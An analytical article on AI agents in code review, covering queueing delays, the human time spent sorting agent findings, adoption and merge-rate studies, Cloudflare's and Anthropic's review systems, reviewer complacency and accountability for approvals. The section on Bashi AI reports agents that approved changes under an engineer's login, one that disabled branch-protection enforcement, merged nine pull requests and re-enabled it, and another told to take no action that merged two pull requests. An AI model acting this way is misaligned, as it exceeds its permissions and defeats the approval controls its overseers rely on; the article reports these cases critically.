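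average time = 1 / (capacity − arrivals)

With 8 arrivals a day, this is 1/(10 − 8), or half a day. If arrivals rise by 20 percent to 9.6, it becomes 1/(10 − 9.6), or two and a half days. The average number of changes waiting or under review rises from 4 to 24.

The time grows so quickly because the team has less spare capacity for catching up. If 8 changes arrive each day and the reviewers miss a day, they can clear the backlog at 2 a day, which takes four days. If 9.6 arrive each day, they can clear only 0.4 a day, and a missed day takes 24 days to make up. Once arrivals reach 10 a day, the formula no longer applies and the backlog keeps growing, as in Ronacher's account of the bottleneck.

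The formula depends on several assumptions:

- Changes arrive independently and at random, at a steady average rate.
- Review times vary randomly in a particular way (an exponential distribution), with many short reviews and a few long ones.
- The team works like a single reviewer who takes one change at a time and finishes it in one go.
- Nobody withdraws a change, and reviewers don't speed up when the queue gets long.
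- These conditions last long enough for the averages to settle.

Real teams violate all of these assumptions. An agent may submit ten changes in an hour, which lengthens the waits. Reviewers may skim when they fall behind, which shortens the waits but lets more faults through. Variation in review times explains only part of the increase, since the average time would still rise from 0.3 to 1.3 days if every review took exactly a tenth of a day.

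The model can roughly reproduce the delays that Chen and Stratton found. Pull requests rose by 23 percent and the share of employees who review by 14 percent, so each reviewer had only about 8 percent more pull requests. That increase would make the average time 49 percent longer if reviewers had previously been busy a little over 80 percent of the time. But the pull requests also needed more comments and corrections, which would have slowed them even without a queue.

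*Code review bottlenecks* (Wang, 2026) describes a similar delay at Assembled, which Wang co-founded. After its engineers adopted coding agents, the median wait for a first review rose from 3.5 hours to over 16 hours, although the company was merging only slightly more pull requests. Assembled then built an automated reviewer that approves low-risk changes.

In the model, if agents approved 1.6 of the 9.6 daily changes without a person, the average time for the rest would fall from two and a half days back to half a day. The real gain would probably be smaller, because low-risk changes tend to be quick to review, and removing them leaves people with slower ones. If the low-risk changes took half as long as an average change, the team could review only about 9.1 of the slower ones a day, and the average time would be about 0.9 days. Any time people spend on the agents' comments would lower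 that capacity further.

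## How much work agent reviewers save and how much they create

An agent's comment takes up a person's time even if the person decides to ignore it. Whether agent reviewers save a team time therefore depends on how much reading they remove and how much sorting of comments they add:

human time = N × (e × r + f × s)

N is the number of changes, e is the share that the agents escalate to a person, and r is the number of minutes a person needs to read one change. The agents report f findings per change, and a person needs s minutes to decide whether each finding is real and worth fixing.

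In an invented example, a team used to review 20 changes a week at 30 minutes each, or 600 minutes in all. That is roughly a week's reviewing for two or three people, based on the averages cited in *Automated Code Review In Practice* (2024) of 6.4 hours a week for open-source developers and 3.2 hours at Google. With coding agents, the team now produces 40 changes a week, an increase close to the one He and colleagues recorded per developer at one company. Its reviewing agents report five findings on every change, which take people 1.5 minutes each to sort, and they escalate 40 percent of the changes for human review. People now read 16 changes instead of 20, but they spend 780 minutes on review, 480 of them reading changes and 300 sorting findings.

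| | Changes | Escalated | Minutes to read one | Findings per change | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 20 | All | 30 | 0 | 600 |
| With agents | 40 | 40% | 30 | 5 | 780 |
| Fewer findings | 40 | 40% | 30 | 2 | 600 |
| Fewer escalations | 40 | 25% | 30 | 5 | 600 |
| No growth in output | 20 | 40% | 30 | 5 | 390 |
| Harder escalated changes | 40 | 40% | 40 | 5 | 940 |

If the reading time per change stays the same, the team saves time only when

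e + (f × s) / r < old number of changes / new number of changes

In the second row, the left side is 0.4 + 0.25 = 0.65 and the right side is 0.5, so the team loses time. One fewer finding per change would save it 60 minutes, the same as lowering the escalated share by five percentage points. If output had tripled, the right side would be 0.33, and the team would lose time even if its agents reported no findings.

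Reading the decision log adds to the total. At two minutes for each of the 40 entries, it would take another 80 minutes.

The formula leaves out the time that a team saves later when a finding prevents a fault. A team can spend more time on review and still save time overall, for example if five minutes of sorting stops an online shop from charging customers twice.

### How many suggestions developers use

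Agents' suggestions are much less likely to end up in the code than people's. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) analysed 278,790 conversations about specific lines of code in 300 open-source projects. Reviewers on GitHub can attach replacement code to a comment, and the code's author can apply it directly. The study counted a suggestion as adopted if a later version changed the same line, came closer to the suggestion than to the original, and survived into the merged code. By this measure, developers adopted 56.5 percent of people's suggestions and 16.6 percent of agents'.

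Agents made far more suggestions than people did, 88,011 compared with 25,673, but developers adopted about the same number from each, 14,600 from agents and 14,500 from people. That left about 73,000 unused suggestions from agents and 11,000 from people. Agents made about six suggestions for each one adopted. If developers looked at them all and took 1.5 minutes on each, they would spend about nine minutes sorting for every agent suggestion they adopted.

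Developers adopted agents' suggestions less often than people's even when both addressed the same kind of problem. For defects, they adopted 53.7 percent of suggestions from people and 16.7 percent from agents, and the gap was slightly wider for code improvements. Part of the gap may be due to the relationship between author and reviewer, since a colleague who can withhold approval is harder to ignore than an agent. The project may also matter, because some projects may leave a reviewing agent switched on without paying it much attention. The comparison uses raw rates, so it can't separate these influences from the quality of the suggestions.

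An unused suggestion can still be useful. Zhong and colleagues examined 383 unused agent suggestions that someone had replied to. In 24.0 percent of them, the developer fixed the problem in a different way. In 28.7 percent the suggested code was wrong, and in 16.4 percent the suggestion was unnecessary or the existing code already handled the problem.

If that last share held for all the unadopted suggestions, about 37 percent of agents' suggestions would have led to some fix. That estimate is probably too high, because more than 85 percent of the conversations that agents start get no reply, and a developer who fixes something is more likely to say so. Counting alternative fixes would also raise the figure for human reviewers.

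### Which comments developers dismiss

Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, used a looser measure and got much higher rates. For 54,713 comments by three agents in 341 popular Python repositories, they checked whether a person or agent had marked the comment's thread as resolved. The rates were 72.9 percent for GitHub's Copilot, 67.2 percent for Cursor, and 54.8 percent for OpenAI's Codex.

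These rates can't be compared with the 16.6 percent, because a developer can mark a thread as resolved either after fixing the problem or just to clear an unhelpful comment. Cynthia and colleagues acknowledge that a resolved comment may have been useless and an open one valuable. The ranking of the three agents is also uncertain. About 88 percent of the resolved comments by Cursor and Codex concerned functional defects, while many of Copilot's concerned documentation or style, which a developer can often fix in seconds.

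Of the 15,652 comments that stayed unresolved, only 1,056 got any reply. Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions in which the author of the pull request had answered the agent, and sorted them by the author's response:

| Author's response | Discussions |
|---|---|
| Accepted the comment but left the thread open | 114 |
| The code is like this on purpose | 112 |
| The comment is wrong | 67 |
| Disagrees, or asks the agent to justify itself | 39 |
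| Needs more discussion | 36 |
| Hands the work to the agent or to a colleague | 31 |
| Will deal with it later | 25 |
| Knows about the problem and accepts it | 19 |
| The code already handles it | 12 |
| Not worth answering seriously | 11 |
| Unclear | 4 |

Apart from accepting a comment, developers most often responded that the agent had objected to something intentional. One agent complained that an alert stayed on the screen too long, and the developer explained that it was meant to stay until the page next loaded. The agent could not have learned this from the changed lines. A team could record such decisions where the agent can read them, but someone would have to spend time writing them and keeping them current.

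Sorting also takes time from people who know the project well. Cynthia and colleagues called the most active fifth of developers in each repository its core developers. These developers said the code was intentional in 29 percent of their discussions, compared with 17 percent for everyone else. The less active developers may have had fewer comments about deliberate choices to answer, or they may not have known which choices those were. If they didn't know, some may have changed code that was fine.

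Developers acted on 75.5 percent of comments that included ready-made replacement code, compared with 64.6 percent of the others. Comments they didn't act on were also longer, averaging 807 characters compared with 617. But a statistical model that combined such features could barely predict which comments developers would act on, scoring 0.58 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. A comment's correctness and importance to the project probably matter more than its format, and the model had no measure of either.

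Comments that are longer or harder to read still take more time to sort. The comments in this collection averaged about 790 characters, compared with 190 in an earlier collection of review comments. Reading 790 characters takes about half a minute, not counting time spent looking at the code. Zhong and colleagues also found agents' comments harder to read, averaging 43 to 44 on a 100-point reading-ease scale, compared with 67 to 73 for people's comments.

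### Pull requests that only agents comment on

In *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality*, Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) looked at pull requests that developers abandon after an agent has reviewed them, a bigger possible waste. They cite a claim by Qodo, a company with a code-reviewing product, that 80 percent of pull requests get no human comments when such agents are used. People may still be reading those changes, because a reviewer can study a change for half an hour and approve it without commenting.

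Chowdhury and colleagues studied AIDev, a public dataset of pull requests written by coding agents. Developers merged 45.2 percent of the 281 pull requests that only agents had commented on, and 68.4 percent of the 1,176 that only people had commented on. When both had commented, the merge rate was 61 to 68 percent, even when most of the comments came from agents.

To find out whether unhelpful comments were to blame, they examined the 98 pull requests that only agents had commented on and that developers had closed without merging. They called a comment "signal" if it raised a serious matter such as a crash, a security hole, a performance problem or poor architecture, and "noise" otherwise. In 59 of the 98, less than 30 percent of the comments were signal. They conclude that noise contributes substantially to abandonment.

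Their data can't support this, because they didn't calculate the same share for the 127 pull requests that developers merged. Those reviews may have been just as noisy. The method also relied on keywords, so a correct comment about confusing documentation could count as noise. GitHub's security scanner, which does a much narrower job than a general reviewer, reviewed 36 of the 98 abandoned pull requests, more than any other agent.

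The difference in merge rates may also have nothing to do with the reviews, because people may not comment on a pull request they never intend to merge. The four groups with any human comments all had merge rates between 61 and 68 percent. That fits this explanation, but it would also fit if even a little human review substantially raised the merge rate.

Merge rates also vary with the agent that wrote the change. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) covers 9,428 agent-written pull requests from 489 Python repositories, also selected using AIDev. Developers merged 90 percent of the pull requests by Codex and 38 percent of those by Devin, Cognition's coding agent. At these rates, a group with 58 percent of its pull requests from Codex and the rest from Devin would have a merge rate of 68 percent. With 14 percent from Codex,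 the rate would be 45 percent. A different mix of agents could therefore produce the whole gap that Chowdhury and colleagues found, even if the reviews had no effect.

The type of task may also matter. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found that developers generally merged narrow, well-defined changes more often than changes that required a broad understanding of the project. A fair comparison of reviewers would match pull requests by author, project and task, or assign reviewers at random.

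### Experiments that measured time

TATA 1mg, an Indian healthcare company, assigned reviewers in roughly this way in the summer of 2024. Khare, Saini and colleagues (*DeputyDev*, 2025) split pull requests into three equal groups. The company's reviewing agent, DeputyDev, commented on one group, and the other two served as controls. Excluding very large and very small changes left 721 pull requests.

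| | With DeputyDev | First control group | Second control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 239 | 244 | 238 |
| Average review time | 198 hours | 240 hours | 278 hours |
| Median review time | 25 minutes | 46 minutes | 47 minutes |

The average fell by 17 percent against the first control group and by 29 percent against the second. *Intuition to Evidence* (2025) reports this as a reduction of 23.09 percent, the midpoint of the two. But the averages of the two control groups, which reviewers handled in the same way, differed by 39 hours, almost as much as the 42 hours between DeputyDev's group and the first control group. A few pull requests that stayed open for weeks must dominate the averages, since half of all reviews took less than an hour. The fall in the median is better evidence, because the two control groups had nearly the same median.

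Even so, the experiment measured elapsed time, so a 240-hour review includes time when nobody was reading the change. Khare and colleagues think DeputyDev helped mainly by giving authors immediate feedback, so they didn't have to wait for a colleague to start. That is a benefit, but the colleague might spend as many minutes reviewing the change as before.

The results for larger changes were also inconsistent. For changes of 201 to 500 lines, reviews with DeputyDev took twice as long per line as in the first control group, but 8 percent less time than in the second. The three groups had only 72 such changes in total. Khare and colleagues describe a design with six specialised agents, but their measurements come from an earlier version in which GPT-4o reviewed everything in one pass. TATA 1mg also sells the tool to other companies.

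Meta came closer to measuring human effort. In *AI-Assisted Fixes to Code Review Comments at Scale* (2025), a person reviews the code as usual, and an AI system writes a patch for each comment that asks for a change, to save the code's author the work. Meta tested the system in randomised trials and recorded how long reviewers had each change open on the review page.

In the first trial, in October and November 2024, both the author and the reviewers saw the patches. Reviewers spent 6.7 percent more time looking at each change, according to the results table (the text gives 5.5 percent). Reviews took longer when the page showed more patches, even if nobody accepted or rejected any. Meta withdrew the feature and changed the page so that reviewers saw the patches only collapsed. In the second trial, review time increased by 1.2 percent, which could easily have been chance.

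On a 30-minute review, 6.7 percent is two minutes. That is less than the 7.5 minutes of sorting in the invented example, but these reviewers already knew the problem each patch addressed because they had raised it themselves. An agent's finding may point to something the reviewer hasn't thought about. The trials also show that a team can reduce the extra review time without improving the agents, by showing their output only to the people who need it.

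A change may take a different amount of time to read when an agent wrote it. Zhong and colleagues found that conversations were 11.8 percent longer when people reviewed agent-written code. The increase was small in absolute terms, from 1.76 comments per conversation to about 1.97, and agents wrote some of the extra comments. A few conversations were far longer. In one with 16 turns, an agent offered to move part of its change into a separate pull request, then said it couldn't create pull requests when the reviewer asked where it was.

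These conversations made up only 2.3 percent of the data, and agents may have worked on different kinds of changes or in different projects. A study by He and colleagues compared changes by the same developer and found no additional rounds of revision for AI-written code.

In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), 239 survey respondents ranked eight review activities by how much time they spend on each, once for human-written changes and once for AI-written changes. Running the code moved up by about one place for AI-written changes, and writing feedback moved down by nearly as much. The rankings don't show whether respondents spent more or less time on review overall. If reviewers spend time running the code instead of writing comments, a count of comments will underestimate the work they put into reviewing AI-written code.

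### Cloudflare's specialists and coordinator

Cloudflare, which runs internet infrastructure, uses critic and judge agents on a large scale. Its *Orchestrating AI Code Review at scale* (2026) describes how up to seven critics review each merge request, GitLab's name for a pull request. Each critic covers one subject, such as security, performance or documentation. A coordinating agent acts as judge. It removes duplicates, speculative findings and false alarms, reads the source code when a finding is uncertain, and then approves or blocks the change.

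An earlier attempt with a single general prompt had produced a lot of vague advice and reported errors that didn't exist, so the specialists' prompts list what to leave out as well as what to report. The security agent, for example, must not report theoretical risks that depend on unlikely conditions. A change of ten lines or fewer usually gets one critic and the coordinator, while any change to security-related files gets the full team.

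The following figures are Cloudflare's own. Between 10 March and 9 April 2026, the system reviewed 48,095 merge requests. It ran an average of 2.7 times per merge request because it also reviews new versions. Half the runs finished within 3 minutes and 39 seconds, and the average run cost $1.19. The agents reported 159,103 findings, or about 3.3 per merge request. Some are probably repeats, because the coordinator has to report an unfixed problem again each time it reviews a new version.

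At this section's invented times of 1.5 minutes to sort a finding and 30 minutes to read a change, sorting all the findings would take about 4,000 hours a month, a sixth of the time needed to read every merge request. Cloudflare reports that its weekly merge requests rose from about 5,600 to over 8,700 as its engineers adopted AI tools. To keep the total time for sorting and reading from rising, people would have to read fewer than 48 percent of the merge requests, or read all of them in less than half the time. Cloudflare doesn't publish how much its engineers still read. It says the system is no replacement for human review, because the agents often miss architectural problems, effects on other systems, and faults that depend on exact timing.

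Cloudflare is proudest that its engineers have rarely had to overrule the system. They can force an approval by writing "break glass" in a comment, and they did so 288 times, on 0.6 percent of merge requests. That percentage isn't a false-alarm rate, because most merge requests never need an override. The coordinator approves a change that has a single warning and blocks one only for a critical finding or a risk to production. The 288 overrides would be about 6 percent of all blocks if the coordinator blocked 5,000 merge requests, and 29 percent if it blocked 1,000.

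Engineers can also dismiss a finding without an override by replying "won't fix". If they reply "I disagree", the coordinator evaluates their reasons and may argue back. These exchanges take human time that the count of 288 overrides doesn't reflect. However, some overrides may have been for urgent repairs rather than mistaken findings.

Cloudflare's breakdown of findings by agent also contradicts its text in one place. The text says the security agent has the highest share of critical findings, at 4 percent, but the breakdown lists 8.6 percent for the code quality agent. More than half of the findings in the breakdown were suggestions, the lowest of three severity levels.

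### Anthropic's review of its own code

Anthropic uses agents to find more faults but leaves every approval to a person. *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* describes the system, which the company runs on nearly all its own pull requests and also sells. Several agents look for bugs at the same time, check each other's findings to remove false alarms, and rank the remaining ones by severity. The findings neither approve nor block a change, according to the product's documentation, *Code Review*.

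Anthropic says that code per engineer grew by 200 percent in a year and that many pull requests were getting only a quick look. With the new system, the share of pull requests with substantive review comments rose from 16 to 54 percent. A tool that posts comments will raise that share whether or not the comments are right, so the figure means little without a measure of their accuracy.

Anthropic reports that engineers marked less than 1 percent of the findings as incorrect. That would be an excellent result if they marked every wrong finding, but if they marked only one in ten, up to 10 percent of the findings could be wrong. Open-source data suggest that developers often don't respond, since more than nine in ten of the unresolved comments that Cynthia and colleagues collected had no reply. Anthropic's engineers may respond more often, but the company doesn't say how often they do.

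| Self-reported | Cloudflare | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The coordinator, unless a person overrules it | A person |
| Findings | 3.3 per merge request | 0.5 on changes under 50 lines, 7.5 on changes over 1,000 lines |
| Recorded disagreement | Overrides on 0.6% of merge requests | Less than 1% of findings marked incorrect |
| Time per review | 3 min 39 s (median) | About 20 min (average) |
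| Cost per review | $1.19 (average) | $15 to $25 (average) |

At Anthropic, a person still approves every change, so the share of changes escalated to a person is effectively 100 percent. The company can save human time only if the agents' findings help people read faster. If output has tripled and people spend the same total time on review, each piece of code gets a third of the human attention it used to get. Anthropic presents the system as a way to review more of that code properly and doesn't claim that it reduces anyone's hours.

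Anthropic's best argument for agent reviewers is a fault that an engineer said they wouldn't have caught on their own. The engineer had changed a single line in a live service, the kind of edit that usually gets a quick approval, and the agents reported that it would break authentication. A few cases like that could easily justify many hours of sorting through the agents' findings, but Anthropic chose the example and doesn't say how often such cases occur.

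Neither company has published how much time its people spent on review before and after it introduced agent reviewers. A company with this many pull requests could measure the difference by combining the methods of the two 2024 experiments. It would assign agent review to pull requests at random, as TATA 1mg did, and record how long people spend looking at each change, as Meta did. It would also have to count the author's time, because an hour saved for the reviewer may become an hour the author spends answering the agents.

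## Whether people still check and understand code that agents have approved

At Anthropic, a person still approves every change after the agents have reviewed it. That person will catch faults the agents missed only by looking for them, and people tend to check a system less once it has proved reliable. Human-factors researchers call this automation complacency (reviewed in Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010). *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke et al., 2026) cites earlier work showing that people monitor automation less closely when they are busy with other tasks, as most code reviewers are.

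In an invented example, reviewing agents let 10 percent of faults through. If a person then catches 60 percent of those, 4 percent of all faults escape. If the person has grown complacent and catches only 20 percent, 8 percent escape. That is twice as many, but still far below the 40 percent that would escape if the careful person reviewed alone. With these catch rates, adding the agents would increase the number of escaped faults only if they let through more than half of all faults.

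Even diligent reviewers can become complacent. If one change in 50 is faulty and a reviewer reads 20 a week, a faulty one comes up about every two and a half weeks. A reviewer who misses it may not find out for months, and until then every quick approval seems to have been right.

Wu and colleagues surveyed 203 developers in August and September 2026 about code review and about the permissions agents ask for while they work, such as running a command or reading a file. Among developers who said they carefully review most or all generated code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without looking closely. A command can delete data without leaving a trace in the code the developer later reads. Developers who knew of security incidents or risky practices approved actions this way more often than others, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful. Heavy users may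 hear of more incidents and also approve more. The answers are self-reports from volunteers, and the researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions after removing careless, duplicate and suspicious ones.

### How often a person looks

Besides collecting opinions, Agarwal and colleagues measured how people review agents' code on GitHub. They retrieved pull requests from 2,860 public repositories in which both people and agents had submitted changes. In mid-2025, more than half of the merged agent-written pull requests had no human review. By February 2026, that share had fallen to about 12 percent, slightly below the share for human-written ones, which held steady at about 14 percent.

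That is a large improvement in coverage, but the person who looks at the code is often the one who asked for the change. The table shows who took part in reviewing merged pull requests, averaged over projects.

| People in the review | Agent-written | Human-written |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 34.5% | 30.5% |
| Only the author, or the developer who invoked the agent | 40.1% | 21.5% |
| One other person | 4.6% | 18.7% |
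| Several people | 20.8% | 29.3% |

(The first row is higher than the figures for February because it includes the early months and gives a small project as much weight as a large one.)

Whether agent-written code gets more or less independent review than human-written code depends on how you count the developer who invoked the agent. If you treat the agent as a tool, that developer is the author, and only the last two rows count as independent review. They add up to 25.4 percent for agent-written changes and 48.0 percent for human-written ones. If you treat the agent as the author, the developer counts as an independent reviewer, and the figure for agent-written changes rises to 65.5 percent, higher than for human-written ones.

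A developer who reviews an agent's code will probably catch some faults and miss others. They didn't write the code, so they may notice the agent's slips, but any mistake in the instructions is their own. In the payment example, the developer had asked the agent to resend the payment request after a timeout, which caused the double charge. A colleague would have been more likely to question the idea. A review by the developer alone also does almost nothing to spread knowledge through the team.

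Teams also skip review more often for some kinds of agent changes than for others. Agarwal and colleagues found that, among projects that merge some changes without review, people had not reviewed 69 percent of agents' changes to tests, 41 percent of their refactorings and 25 percent of their bug fixes. For human-written changes, the rates ranged from 8 to 14 percent across types. The researchers take this as a sign that projects decide what to review by perceived risk. Tests look harmless because customers never run them, but agents sometimes write tests that check nothing, so skipping their review seems unwise.

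*These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) examines 33,596 agent-written pull requests from the AIDev dataset. Of these, 61.4 percent had no recorded review, and another 22.7 percent had comments only from agents. Much of this lack of human review reflects the projects where the agents worked. In repositories with pull requests from both agents and people, a person took part in reviewing 30.1 percent of the agents' pull requests and 30.8 percent of the human ones.

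In those repositories, 25.9 percent of human comments on agents' pull requests were instructions to an agent, such as telling it to fix a formatting failure, compared with 1.6 percent on human-written ones. Duma and colleagues couldn't reliably separate real criticism from comments like "thanks" and "LGTM" (looks good to me), so the remaining comments include both. They also don't count silent approvals as reviews, so they miss people who read the code carefully without commenting and include people who type "LGTM" without reading it.

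Amplifying's *Coding Agents* reports that 44.3 percent of 230 agent-written pull requests merged in May and June 2026 had no human reviewer, which doesn't match the fall to 12 percent. Sampling error alone is about six points either way, and the result depends heavily on the mix of agents, since people reviewed 87.5 percent of Cursor's pull requests but 33.3 percent of Claude Code's. The two figures may not conflict if Amplifying doesn't count the developer who invoked the agent as a reviewer.

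### Whether reviewers become less watchful

Coverage can rise while each review gets shallower. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests between January and July 2025. The share of reviews that ended in approval rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second. Both figures are low because many reviews only leave comments. Between the first and last tenths of each reviewer's history, approvals rose from 27.9 to 42.4 percent, requests for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 percent, and comments per review fell from 1.01 to 0.79.

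The approval rate for human-written pull requests in the same repositories fell over those months, so reviewers hadn't just become more lenient in general. The agents' pull requests hadn't become smaller either. The median wait for a review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which Yu and colleagues attribute to longer queues rather than more time spent reading.

Yu and colleagues offer three explanations for why reviewers approved more. Reviewers may have learned, correctly, that the agents deserve more trust, a backlog may have pushed them towards approval, or they may have approved out of habit. Yu and colleagues favour habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also cut their comments most. They argue that a reviewer whose trust had grown for good reasons would still inspect the code as thoroughly and comment as much.

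This argument is weak because the number of comments doesn't show how carefully a reviewer read the code. If the agents' code improved, careful reviewers would approve more and comment less. Reviewers may also have learned to give the agents better instructions, which would explain why approval rose with a reviewer's experience. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that they have no measure of the code's quality, and without one the data can't show whether reviewers approved more out of habit or out of justified trust.

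A follow-up on the same data weakens the case for habit a little further. *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026) confirmed the rise in approvals but found no decline in how informative 10,104 comments were. Vocabulary, references to specific code and requests for action all held steady, and comments still averaged about 17.5 words. Reviewers were writing fewer comments without making them less informative, which would happen if the code had improved or if reviewers had started to skim most changes and read a few properly.

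The growth in review coverage that Agarwal and colleagues report is compatible with this habituation, although they present the two as opposites. They counted whether any person reviewed a change, while Yu and colleagues looked at what regular reviewers decided. A project could easily start requiring a review of every agent-written change while its reviewers approve those changes faster each month. The periods also barely overlap, since the data on habituation end in July 2025, when the growth in coverage had just begun.

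*Silent Reliance or Diligent Review* (Li, Popescu and Izadi, 2026) examines 212,297 agent-written pull requests. People typically responded within 12 minutes, and 73.9 percent of the pull requests were merged without modification. The researchers interpret this as a sign of "silent reliance", but it is ambiguous in the same way, because good code also needs no modification.

### A theory of what makes review shallow

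Agarwal and colleagues concluded that such counts can't show what causes them, so they built a theory of the possible causes. They used a language model to label passages in 3,100 blog articles and Reddit threads, with a quotation to support each label. The model was run with three sets of instructions: one neutral, one to look for harms and one to look for benefits. The researchers then assembled the theory by hand. It has 26 factors and 67 relationships between them, and most of the paths run through two factors, the attention a reviewer gives a change and the reviewer's skill.

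Reviewers skim when they each have more code to review, and a long run of reviewing wears down their motivation to do it well. Polished code also makes them less careful. GitHub's *Agent pull requests are everywhere. Here’s how to review them* warns its users about this, citing a January 2026 study in which agents' code contained more redundancy than people's but left reviewers feeling better. Sceptical reviewers who treat the agent as a confident but mediocre junior read more closely and catch more, but take longer.

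Agents' code is also harder to judge, however carefully the reviewer reads it, because often no person had a reason for writing it that way. The reviewer has to infer what the code was intended to do before checking whether it does that.

Reviewers who skim learn less about the program and get less practice at spotting faults, so their next review can be worse even if they try harder. According to the theory, even reviewers who pay full attention leave the team understanding less of the code if they concentrate on purpose and architecture, as people like Danjou and Osmani want them to.

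The developers in the sample disagree about whether fully automated review makes code better or worse, and whether it makes code more or less secure. One source claims that a reviewing product catches about 82 percent of planted bugs, and another says that automated reviewers catch style problems but miss the faults that appear under load. Both could be right about their own systems. When Xiang and colleagues had two models review each other's programs, one model's reviews helped and the other's did harm.

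The third disputed relationship is between a team's review rules and how long changes wait. Agarwal and colleagues think that requiring human review only for important changes shortens the wait, while requiring it for every change lengthens it.

All of this is a theory of what developers believe. Some of the documents come from companies that sell review tools, and a language model may have written others. Agarwal and colleagues say they haven't tested the theory, but its claims are specific enough to test. A company could randomly give some reviewers ten changes a week and others twenty, hide the same faults in both sets, and see whether the busier group misses more.

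### What a team loses when nobody reads the code

Zhong and colleagues collected review conversations and sorted the opening comment of each into the categories that Bacchelli and Bird had used at Microsoft. More than 95 percent of the agents' comments suggested an improvement or reported a defect. People also asked what the code was for, discussed tests, and explained conventions to the author.

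Most of the questions reviewers ask don't lead to code changes, but they spread knowledge of the code. If agents do all the commenting, a team can get more defect reports and still lose most of these exchanges.

How much understanding teams lose is harder to say, because much of the evidence is self-reported. In LeadDev's survey, for example, only 26 percent of respondents were very confident that they understood AI-written changes as well as human-written ones, but people can overestimate or underestimate their own understanding. Wu and colleagues cite an experiment in which people with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than people without one but were more likely to believe it was secure. That experiment compared belief with a measured result, which a survey can't do, but it tested writing code rather than reviewing it.

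A more direct test would be to give developers a fault in a part of the program they are responsible for, then record how long they take to find it and whether their first diagnosis is right. Researchers could compare parts where people had read the changes with parts where only agents had. The developers should be allowed to use agents during the test, since they would in a real outage.

Supporters of agent review expect such a test to show little difference, because an agent can explain any code on demand. An agent can read the whole program in minutes, while a colleague who reviewed a change last year has probably forgotten most of it. Asking an agent is already better than asking colleagues for questions such as which parts of the program call the payment function.

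Developers still have to know what to ask an agent. One who believes that a timeout means the customer wasn't charged has no reason to ask about late replies. An agent can work out what the code does, but it can't always infer why the shop wanted it if nobody wrote the reason down. People and models both tend to accept plausible explanations, and a person who doesn't know the program has little to check them against. On-demand explanations probably replace much of what developers used to memorise, but less of the judgement they use to notice that something looks wrong.

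### Who answers for a merged change

Most teams assume that the person who approved a change will answer for it. In *Who Approved This?*, Manji (2026) examined the records of Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers that makes credit analysis software, where he is the technical lead. He couldn't always tell from the records who had approved a change.

From 3 October 2026, every merge into the main branch needed an approval from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges in the following two weeks had one, excluding routine bot updates. In 71 cases, or 27 percent, the only valid approval came from an agent using Manji's account. For 57 of these, there were also signs that an agent had worked on the change. GitHub's record shows one person writing each of those changes and another approving it, but there may have been no person doing either.

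Manji decided some of the 71 approvals himself and had an agent submit them. He left others to the agent and kept no record of which were which, so an agent's approval doesn't prove that nobody read the change. Agents may also have done some of the reviewing for the other 192 merges. One engineer has agents read the change, run the tests and draft the review, then checks their findings before posting the review under his or her own name.

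Manji was preparing for an audit under SOC 2, a standard for how companies protect their customers' data. He says that under criterion CC8.1 a company should authorise, test and approve its changes in a controlled way, but that a second person doesn't have to review them. Bashi AI had chosen approval by a non-author as its evidence. According to Manji, the draft source code rules of SLSA, a framework for protecting software from tampering, do require two trusted persons to agree to each change to a protected branch. A SOC 2 auditor might therefore accept an agent's approval under a person's name if the company disclosed it, but the agent could hardly count as a second trusted person under SLSA.

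Manji reports that approvals by GitHub's Copilot reviewer can now count towards the number a project requires. But when GitHub's own coding agent writes a change, approval by the developer who requested the change doesn't count. In effect, GitHub treats that developer as the author, which is the stricter of the two readings of Agarwal and colleagues' data. Open-source projects have mostly settled on similar principles. Their policies generally allow AI help but require contributors to disclose it, keep a person involved and accept responsibility, according to research summarised in *Plausible Is Not Enough*.

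It is hard to take responsibility for agents that can act without your knowledge. Manji's agents used his login, which let them change the approval rules. On 25 September, one of them switched off enforcement for administrators, merged nine pull requests with its helpers, and then switched enforcement back on. In August, an agent explicitly told to do research and take no action had merged two pull requests. Manji wrote 45 standing corrections for his agents over the following weeks, but 35 were only text, with nothing to enforce them.

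He recommends giving agents their own accounts, counting approvals only from a list of people, and letting only people change the rules. He also warns that a decision record isn't independent evidence if the agent can write it. That warning applies to the decision log for the payment change, which names who may overrule the judge but contains nothing that a person entered. When a change needs a person's acceptance, that person should record the acceptance through a login that no agent can use.

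A team also has to say what an approval means. At Bashi AI, according to Manji, it can mean that a person checked the agents' findings and accepted the change without reading every line. One engineer approved two changes on the condition that somebody fix a misleading figure. GitHub recorded two ordinary approvals, and both changes went in without the fix. A reviewer who wants a fix first should request changes instead, because GitHub doesn't enforce conditions written in an approval.

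### Keeping people attentive

Yu and colleagues suggest rotating reviewers, checking long runs of approvals by one person, and showing reviewers their approval rate over time alongside later defects, but they tested none of these. Rotation spreads knowledge, but it also sends changes to people who know the code less well. Long runs of approvals are a weak warning sign, because a careful reviewer who finds fault with 5 percent of changes will approve 50 in a row about 8 percent of the time.

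Sorting changes by risk is more promising, because reviewers read fewer changes and a larger share of those are faulty. Suppose five of 100 changes are faulty and four of those are among the 20 riskiest. Someone who reads all 100 can find at most one faulty change in every 20, while someone who reads only the 20 riskiest can find one in every five. The remaining faulty change goes through unread. The best real evidence is still Meta's record with RADAR, but RADAR gets only the safer changes, and the record doesn't show whether Meta's reviewers became more attentive to the rest.

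A team needs random rechecks anyway to measure its judge, and they would also cover what sorting leaves out. For the team with 40 changes a week, rechecking two would take about an hour. If the reviewer then explained each change to a colleague, the team would keep some of its understanding of code that agents normally approve alone.

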